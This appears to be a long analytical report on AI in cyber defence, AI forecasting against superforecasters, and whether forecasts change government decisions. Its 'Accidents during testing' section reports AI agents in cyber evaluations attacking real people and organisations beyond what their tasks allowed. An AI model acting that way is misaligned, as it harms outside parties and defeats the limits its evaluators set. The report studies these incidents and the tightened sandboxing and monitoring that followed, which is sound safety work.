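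Open-source projects have been closer to the slow end. Almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, though many of the reports were recent. If defenders had a seven-month lead over attackers, it would have run out with most of these flaws still unpatched.

Mythos Preview may keep its lead over open-weight models for longer than earlier models did. If the usual gap applied, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat such a large jump. A British and American assessment in July found that Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, was still far behind the leading American models at offensive tasks (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Haigh expects open-weight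 models to reach Astra's level of cyber capability during 2027.

Finding a flaw first is little help to defenders once a published fix has revealed it to attackers. In May 2025, the NCSC said that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. If attackers need five days to exploit a flaw and a company installs the update after 14, the company is exposed for nine days, however early defenders found the flaw. Most British businesses had no policy of installing updates within 14 days. Haigh now recommends dealing with flaws within hours.

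The lead therefore most helps companies, such as browser makers, that can repair their own software and update their users' machines automatically. A factory whose machines run on software that nobody supports any more can't do either, and Haigh advises replacing such systems or disconnecting them from the internet.

### Who gets the lead

AI companies largely decide who can use their strongest models for defence. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview. The public versions of OpenAI's Astra models have safeguards meant to prevent their use in cyberattacks. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it would widen access and loosen these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

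Choosing large software makers as the first partners is sensible because one browser fix protects everyone who installs it. But an attacker may prefer a flaw in a town council's own website, which no browser maker will inspect. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected a divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors, where security tends to be weaker. Programmes that choose partners for their importance are likely to miss many of these businesses.

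Defenders without special access can still use an open-weight model. AISI notes that an organisation can host one privately and keep its data to itself, which could suit a hospital. But attackers get the model at the same time, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive work. The hospital's lead in the head-start model is therefore zero, and it has none of the protection that early access gives a selected partner.

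Wider access to closed models would narrow this difference, but each new user adds a risk of misuse or theft. A company could instead keep its model private, scan excluded organisations' software itself and send them the results. The experience of open-source maintainers suggests that these organisations would also need people to act on the results.

### Accidents during testing

Some of the harm in 2026 came from testing, with no outside attacker involved. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it against real systems.

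AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, after restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering its test design. The paper describes the institute's incident as one of several across the sector. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Other cases involved Meta and Google, and OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

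These incidents are a downside of measuring cyber capability that the original objections to defensive research mostly overlooked. Without testing, governments would know much less about what the models can do, so the incidents don't show that testing should stop. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection. This made the test less realistic, but it kept the error in setting up the network from endangering anyone outside it, though the error could still distort the results.

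### Has defence sped up the race?

In the clearest documented decisions, cyber risk slowed work down. Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. Anthropic had earlier withheld Mythos Preview from the public for a similar reason.

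The evidence on how much these decisions slowed AI development is indirect. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the August pause probably didn't delay it by long. By December, AISI had tested a successor that solved Zero Energy at 39 per cent of the cost. A company can also keep improving a model that the public can't use, so restrictions on release don't necessarily slow development.

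The evidence that defence has sped up development is weaker. Booz Allen urges the United States to "create and sustain cyber overmatch", partly by accelerating the use of AI agents in both offence and defence. Khlaaf and Myers West criticised this kind of argument in military AI, and Booz Allen could profit from the spending. But a recommendation doesn't show that any developer trained a model sooner. Developers also have commercial reasons to hurry, so a company that mentions defence when it launches a model might have launched it just as soon anyway.

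Cyberattacks can also strengthen the case for restraint in developing AI. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control. A planned law would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Neither has yet slowed an AI developer, but both suggest that cyber threats don't only make governments want faster AI.

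Better evidence would be a record of a specific decision, such as minutes showing that a company brought a training run forward because defenders needed the model, or that a regulator dropped a test for the same reason. Investigators would also need to know what the company had planned before anyone argued that defenders needed the model.

### A fairer test of attack and defence

AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would allow a more direct comparison. Researchers could run the same attack with and without AI on each side. These invented results show how often the attacker might succeed:

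| | Defender without AI | Defender with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 10% | 4% |
| Attacker with AI | 60% | 15% |

In this example, AI helps both sides, but attackers gain more, because their success rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent once everyone has it. If the rate fell to 6 per cent instead, defenders would gain more. Defenders who get AI first face a 4 per cent risk until attackers catch up, while those who never get it face a 60 per cent risk. A policy could therefore improve the balance for well-equipped companies and still leave a poorly equipped hospital much worse off.

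Researchers would also have to check the results against real attacks. The most useful record would be a count of exploited flaws before and after April 2026, when Project Glasswing began. It should separate flaws that attackers found themselves from those they learned about through a published fix. If attackers were exploiting many more flaws they had found themselves, that would suggest they are catching up at discovery, and defenders would need earlier access to new models. If the increase were mostly in flaws learned from published fixes, installing fixes faster would help more than another model that finds flaws.

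## Can AI forecast world events better than people?

The second strand of systemic safety aims to give leaders better warning of what might happen, so it depends on how well AI can forecast. When Woodside and Hendrycks proposed the work in 2022, they hoped AI would eventually forecast geopolitical events better than any person. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months. Nobody has yet shown convincingly that AI is better, and there is little evidence of how well it forecasts distant or rare events, including the sudden crises that motivated the research.

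### From question to probability

One question in a 2026 tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus was whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock market listing before 15 March. A forecasting system first works out what would count as a yes. It then splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the company has hired banks and how long similar companies took to file. It turns these into search queries, collects news, and discards articles that are irrelevant or out of date. When researchers test a system on a past event, they must also exclude everything published after a cutoff date.

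The language model then uses this material to estimate a probability. Metaculus's standard prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and to keep in mind that the world usually changes slowly. Many systems calculate a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If 2 of 40 comparable companies filed within ten weeks of similar rumours, a forecaster might start at 5 per cent and adjust for news about OpenAI.

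A model can give a different answer each time it is run, so the system collects several forecasts and combines them. Metaculus's standard bots run the same prompt five times. More elaborate systems use several models, one of which is given the others' reasoning before it produces the final forecast.

The last step is recalibration, which corrects a habit such as excessive caution. A common method, Platt scaling, adjusts the odds. In a simplified form:

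New odds = (old odds)^a

With a = 1.5, a forecast of 70 per cent becomes 78 per cent and one of 90 per cent becomes 96 per cent. Developers choose the value of a that would have worked best on earlier questions.

### Scoring the answers

Researchers often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

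A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

Squaring the errors helps explain why combining forecasts works. Suppose two runs give 60 and 90 per cent, and the event happens. They score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. The average forecast, 75 per cent, scores 0.0625.

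A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, when a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on 70 per cent of those days. But a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 33 per cent of the yes-or-no questions had the answer yes. Someone who answered 33 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated overall and scored about 0.22 without knowing anything about the individual questions. A good forecaster also has to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

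### Early systems

Autocast, a 2022 benchmark by Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others, combined thousands of questions from forecasting tournaments with dated news articles. Models did far worse than human forecasters, though increasing their size and giving them relevant news improved the results. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news and combined several forecasts. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd.

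ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, tests forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that the answers therefore can't be in a model's training data. In the early results, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accuracy) came first, and the median forecast from members of the public came second, ahead of every model.

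By October 2025 the public's median had fallen to 22nd place. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A reader commenting on the institute's update objected that it compared one model's forecast with the median of many people's forecasts. The objection was reasonable, since combining forecasts helps both people and models, but many later AI entries also combined forecasts.

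### Level with superforecasters, with an old baseline

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equality, because a small real difference could easily go undetected.

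Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, where AI has an advantage because it can look up a lot of data quickly. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgement about a single event. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. In the July results, Cassi became the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on the market questions.

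There is little human data for this comparison. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, reports that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions had known outcomes. The AI systems faced different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result is better than the market. Cassi averaged −0.0220 (95 per cent interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). The two intervals mostly overlap.

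Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. If teams are as much better as the company believes, AI has only matched a weakened version of the human method. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

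### The same questions at the same time

Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by giving new questions to both AI bots and its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records on the platform. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of ten leading bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so that luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect the selection.

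The conditions were good for the humans. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had 90 minutes at the end of that period and couldn't see the Pros' answers.

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the score is:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave that outcome 72 per cent and the Pros gave it 80 per cent, the bots score −10.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

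| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is an estimate based on the reported p-value of 0.935. In Q2 2025, when Metaculus found the Pros clearly ahead, the bots typically gave the right answer a probability about 18 per cent lower than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1 per cent, like that between probabilities of 79 and 80 per cent. The spring interval rules out a Pro lead as large as the previous year's, but either team could have been slightly better.

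The best individual forecasters are still human. In spring, Pros would have taken nine of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard. In summer, they took the top four places and six of the top ten. Adding more bots to a team didn't help either, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

AI has progressed faster than suggested by the trend Metaculus (2026) reported in February, which projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. But that projection used major models with a standard prompt, while the bots that nearly matched the Pros were mostly specialised systems.

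### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had made forecasts on questions such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. AI systems came first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath, built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

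The newspaper gives neither the scores nor the number of questions, so its account doesn't show how close the result was. With hundreds of entrants, the winner probably had some luck. Luck alone is less likely to explain why three AI systems finished in the top five, and an AI from the company Preseen had already come third in the spring Cup. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The Cup also rewards forecasters who stay close to the right answer for longest, which favours a machine that can reliably check the news every day.

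Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The next Cup ends on 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026). A second AI win would make it much less likely that the first was a fluke.

### When the answer leaks into the test

Claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters began well before 2026, and many relied on backtests, in which a system forecasts past events as if it did not know the outcomes. In 2024 Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety announced a forecaster called FiveThirtyNine. It scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd, where lower is better. Its forecasts were recalibrated but the crowd's were not, and without recalibration it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Halawi then tried it informally on other questions and did not find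 the same advantage.

A backtest can leak answers in two ways. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search may return a page updated after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it learned doesn't solve the first problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore an outcome they had learned in training and models that had never learned it.

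The AIA Forecaster, one of the more careful systems, scored 0.108 in a backtest against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65 per cent of search results. That sounds negligible, but a system that reads 20 results per question would have a 28 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak if leaks were spread at random:

1 − 0.9835²⁰ ≈ 0.28

Not every leak gives away the answer, and several may affect the same question. Even so, a system with a true score of 0.120 would appear to score 0.108 if leaks gave it the answer to one question in ten. The developers also tested their system on 64 live market questions, too few to tell whether it was more or less accurate than the market. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments now use questions about the future, so leaks don't affect their recent results.

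### How much comes from the market price

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, taken ten days before the forecast is due, so a model can do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus calculated what a pure copier would score. The figures below use the benchmark's index, on which always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

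| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The test models, which had no access to news, did little better than chance without the market price. When they were given the price, they would have done better to copy it exactly. Of 527 entries with enough answered questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none was reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price when tested separately, and testing them separately is defensible because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters also saw the price, so copying doesn't explain why Cassi ranks beside them. But because both had the price, nobody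 should expect the same accuracy on a question that no market covers.

Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions from November 2024. The AI system did as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better, giving a 100 per cent chance of a cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. That advantage is small, since a correct forecast of 92 per cent has a Brier score of only 0.0064. The test can't have covered many decisions, since the Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled ones a year.

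Trading profits are better evidence of independent judgement, because a system that copies the market's forecasts can't beat the market. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch made 6 per cent on $100,000 in a few months, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million. But the second return was among the largest in the history of Kalshi, a prediction market, and journalists rarely report small traders' losses.

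### Distant and rare events

Nearly all this evidence concerns the near future. The spring Metaculus questions had answers by May, and the Cup covers about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench's answered questions are mostly its shortest-term ones. People find events further ahead harder to forecast. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were about as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were at 60 days. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

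AI systems will also answer questions about the distant future. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, the system gave a 7 per cent chance, with sensible reasons including the number of cold viruses and the difficulty of measuring infections. Nobody will know for years whether to trust it on such long-range questions.

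Forecasts of rare events are difficult to test even over short periods. Suppose 99 independent events each have a 1 per cent chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 1 per cent every time, while another says 0.1 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the events happens, and then the second forecaster gets the better score despite understating every risk tenfold. The first does better on average, but only by about 0.0001 in Brier score, which is far too small to detect in a tournament. Under Metaculus's logarithmic score, the second forecaster would lose 230 points if one of the events happened, but the test must still include enough rare events for some to occur.

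Woodside and Hendrycks wrote in 2022 that measuring forecasts of extreme events would take decades of historical data. Current benchmarks contain many unlikely events, but mostly ones with an obvious answer. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100. Some developers also cap their bots' forecasts, as 38 per cent of prize-winning bot makers did in autumn 2025. A cap protects a bot's score from one disastrous mistake, but a bot that never goes below 2 per cent, for instance, cannot distinguish a danger of 1 in 50 from one of 1 in 5,000.

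Leaders also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a war is if they impose sanctions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these in about 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A year later, experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead a leader who needs to know what sanctions would change, because governments tend to impose them when war is already likely.

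### Better models or better methods?

Woodside and Hendrycks played down the link between forecasting skill and intelligence, but AI systems' forecasting skill has turned out to depend heavily on their general capability. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt but different models or search methods. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.32 points per question relative to the other bots when set to reason at length (95 per cent interval 7.18 to 15.45), and 4.56 on its standard setting (1.33 to 7.79). In all eight pairs that compared a model at two reasoning settings, the version that reasoned more did better. No search provider was clearly better than the others. Ten of the best independent bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later model, though Metaculus's own bots using GPT-5.2 and the much older o3 scored almost the same.

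Forecasting methods also improve results somewhat. In a survey of 39 bot makers from autumn 2025, Metaculus found that the choice of scaffolding, the program that directs a model's research and combines its answers, made much more difference once everyone used a leading model. The best plain bot came second of 96 in Q2 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 the following spring. The first drop suggests that specialised methods had improved, but the second only reflects a larger field, since 14th and 18th were both about a tenth of the way down the table.

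The five best specialised bots in autumn 2025 beat their plain counterparts by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the extra methods were equivalent to roughly six to twelve months of progress. Astral Codex Ten's later estimate is six months. Most of the improvement since 2022 therefore seems to have come from stronger models, although the two sources are hard to separate because stronger models also make better use of these methods.

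Their expectation that much of the work would leave the underlying models unchanged has proved more accurate. Searching, repeating a forecast, and combining and recalibrating the results all happen outside the model, so Liang could win the Cup without making any language model more capable.

Training a model to forecast is the main exception, because it might also improve the model's general reasoning. Mantic trained an open-weight model on questions with known answers and raised its backtest score from 38.6 to 45.8. Researchers could check for wider effects by testing the model on mathematics and programming before and after training. Until they do, a team worried about side effects can skip the training and wait about six months for a general model that forecasts as well as today's specialised systems.

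## Do better forecasts and advice improve institutional decisions?

An accurate forecast improves a decision only if it answers a question that the decision depends on, and the decision-maker sees it in time, trusts it as much as it deserves, and acts differently because of it. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus have produced good evidence that AI can now accurately forecast events over the next few months. There is much less evidence about whether these other conditions are met.

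An invented example shows why they matter. Suppose 80 per cent of forecasts are accurate enough to use, 30 per cent of those concern a decision somebody is about to make, half of those arrive in time, half of those are believed, and a fifth of those change the decision:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.012

About one forecast in 83 makes a difference. Raising accuracy to 90 per cent raises this only to one in 74, while doubling the share of forecasts that concern a real decision raises it to one in 42. Once forecasts are fairly accurate, the later steps have much more room for improvement.

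### Forecasting with an AI assistant

The largest trial of people forecasting with AI help is already rather old. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*) asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six quantities five weeks ahead. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

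The table shows the average error across all six questions and across four of them. The researchers scaled the errors to make the questions comparable, and lower is better.

| Question | Control | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Migrants arriving in Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
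| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Dollar-rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The two assistants reduced the average error by 24 and 28 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. It is odd that the biased assistant helped at all, because its answer was 471 per cent too high when the researchers asked it directly for the number of migrants. Participants could type in any number, and some guesses were far off, so even a poor assistant may have helped by suggesting a plausible order of magnitude. If so, the trial provides little evidence of how much an assistant would help an experienced analyst who already knows roughly how many migrants arrive each month.

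The Bitcoin question also strongly affected the comparison. Without it, the careful assistant reduced error by 41 per cent and the biased one by 29 per cent, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that assistants made the crowd worse by making forecasts alike, but this remains a concern. According to the review of earlier research in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), AI advice can suppress what individuals know and reduce the diversity that makes group judgements accurate.

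It is also unclear what people add now that AI forecasts well on its own. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament to predict the success of new ventures, in which no average of one person's and one model's predictions beat the best model. But the researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so the people and models had no chance to correct each other.

### Accurate forecasts that analysts rarely cited

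American intelligence agencies had accurate forecasts long before they had capable AI, and barely used them. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) studied two programmes. The first was a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where staff traded in points instead of money. Between 2010 and 2020 it collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One interviewee estimated that analysts cited it in 10 to 20 finished reports in total. The second was the research competition won by the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters. None of the interviewees knew of any finished report that used forecasts from the competition's polls.

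The market's accuracy is disputed. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found it more accurate than conventional intelligence reports. Those reports rarely gave probabilities, so five outside analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) argued that this evidence was inconclusive. Still, doubts about accuracy can't fully explain why analysts ignored the market, since many had never learned how accurate it was.

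Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such programmes could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
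| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| Nobody could see the reasoning behind the forecasts | 8% |

One former analyst had assumed the market was for bored colleagues without a real job. Others feared that it would create a record of their mistakes, or disliked a system that gave a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's. The percentages are rough because they reflect the opinions of a small group that already knew the programmes. But the two most common obstacles have little to do with the quality of the forecasts, which suggests that better technology is unlikely to solve the problem.

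Britain's experience seems similar. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, presented the British government's forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, as a possible model for the United States. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* notes that the platform's results were not public. A former Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that the government has since closed its internal forecasting market.

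The same former adviser describes how a forecast can fail to reach a minister. An official puts a percentage in a briefing, and the minister's private office or a senior official sends the briefing back as too technical. If the minister does see the number, they may not know what to do with it. The Swift Centre trains officials in forecasting, so its director has an interest in blaming poor implementation, but the American interviews support the general point.

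Companies have had trouble too. Michael Story, in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments to organisations*, says that few companies have tried internal forecasting projects and most of those have abandoned them. Story worked on the Good Judgment Project, so readers might have expected him to recommend such projects.

The clearest success comes from the Czech Republic, where a forecasting team approached ministries directly. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* reports that widely circulated estimates in 2022 predicted tens of thousands of refugees from Ukraine by the end of the year, but the true figure was over 430,000. Several ministries used the team's study to plan housing, schooling and employment support. The question mattered because officials had to decide how many places to provide. The team also found that officials needed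 a lot of guidance from people they trusted, and warned that working on questions nobody can act on may discourage officials from using forecasts at all.

### When a probability changes a decision

One of the American interviewees argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. This is sometimes true, and simple arithmetic shows when. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the event happened. On average it is worth taking if:

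Probability > C / L

If a ministry can spend $2 million on emergency housing that would save $20 million in a refugee crisis, it should do so whenever the probability of a crisis is above 10 per cent. Raising the forecast from 5 to 20 per cent would change the ministry's decision, but raising it from 20 to 40 per cent would not. Forecasters could therefore ask officials for their threshold first, and concentrate on questions where the probability might cross it.

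The formula also helps evaluate a common argument for spending more on forecasting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, as saying that a one-point improvement in accuracy would be worth tens of billions of dollars, given what the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost. That would be true only if the extra accuracy had changed a decision about those wars. It would have saved nothing if leaders had already decided to invade or cared about something the forecast didn't measure.

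### AI forecasts in government

There is very little public evidence that governments used AI forecasts in 2025 and 2026. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute says that the institute's research on AI forecasting interested senior decision-makers in American national security, and that its other work has influenced AI companies' safety policies. Most details are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the work changed any decisions.

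In one public example, the institute's forecasters predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and the funder Coefficient Giving cited the tournament when it invited proposals for better benchmarks. The forecast contributed to a decision, but the funder already took a strong interest in AI and forecasting, which makes it much easier to persuade than a typical ministry.

The comment was a reply to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, which argues that forecasting has produced too little for the thousands of person-years and tens of millions of dollars a year spent on it. The institute's chief executive concedes that the impact has been far smaller than hoped, but expects AI to make good forecasts over 100 times cheaper. Officials could then ask exactly what they wanted to know, upload confidential documents and get a detailed explanation.

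This would fix some of the earlier problems. An official could ask about next month's decision instead of relying on the questions in a tournament, and an immediate answer is less likely to arrive too late. But AI gives analysts no new career reason to cite a forecast that contradicts their boss. The American interviewees thought creating one would take a powerful supporter of forecasting, such as an official who controlled a budget or asked to see the forecasts in every briefing. Sixty per cent also favoured requiring analysts to mention relevant forecasts and explain any disagreement. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

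### Help with questions and options

The advisory tools in the 2021 agenda were meant to help when, for example, a minister does not know which question to ask. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that the tools could eventually identify who a decision would affect, propose ways to measure success, and point out trade-offs.

There seems to be demand for help choosing questions. Michael Story, the Swift Centre's director, reports that people building AI forecasting tools, including some in government, keep finding that users would rather have this help than a probability. Story also recalls, in an interview quoted in the Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters?*, that Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, found qualitative explanations among the most useful things he received during the pandemic, but did not say the same of forecasts.

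Tests of such tools are rarer than tests of forecasting. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) comes fairly close to one. Groups discussed sports forecasts, some with AI agents that joined the conversation without being asked. When choosing between two teams, groups with agents were more accurate than the betting odds implied (p = 0.002), but their advantage over groups without agents was borderline (p = 0.050). On over/under bets, both kinds of group did worse than the odds implied. Yet over 80 per cent of survey respondents said the agents helped them forecast better. An institution that judged the tool by its users' opinions would be much more confident in it than these results justify.

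A better test would use past decisions that experts have studied closely. Researchers could give a tool only what the officials knew at the time, then count the factors it raised that the officials had missed and that later proved important. They would also have to count the irrelevant suggestions, because a minister with ten minutes to read a list of 50 concerns probably wouldn't notice the crucial one even if the list included it.

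AI can also help a group find options that its members can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

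In the experiments, which involved 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, by 56 per cent to 44 in the main comparison. Groups also tended to move towards a shared position. This is good evidence that AI can summarise a disagreement fairly, but the system does not check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. The participants also had no power to carry out what they agreed. Ministers bargaining over a budget have more reason to misstate their opinions, and would find it easier to manipulate a system that relies on what people write.

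### Trusting the adviser too much

Woodside and Hendrycks recorded an objection from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book *Antifragile*, that reliance on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to rare disasters. Suppose every crisis costs a country 10 units. A new forecasting tool gives warning of 80 per cent of crises, and preparation cuts the cost of those to 4. Because leaders trust the tool, they also run down their general reserves, so a crisis without warning now costs 40. The average cost becomes:

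0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.2

The country is worse off with the tool, even though the tool is right most of the time. If leaders had kept their reserves, the average would have been 5.2. The objection is therefore strongest when forecasts are used to justify cutting protection, and much weaker when they are used only to justify adding it. Nobody has yet shown that AI can forecast rare events well, so a low probability from an AI system is a poor reason to cancel an emergency stockpile.

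Persuasion makes over-reliance more likely. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Suppose an AI adviser is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. A sceptical minister who rejects half of the bad advice acts on five errors. If the adviser is so persuasive that the minister rejects only one of the ten, the minister acts on nine. The minister would presumably accept more of the good advice too, so the overall effect depends on how harmful the errors are.

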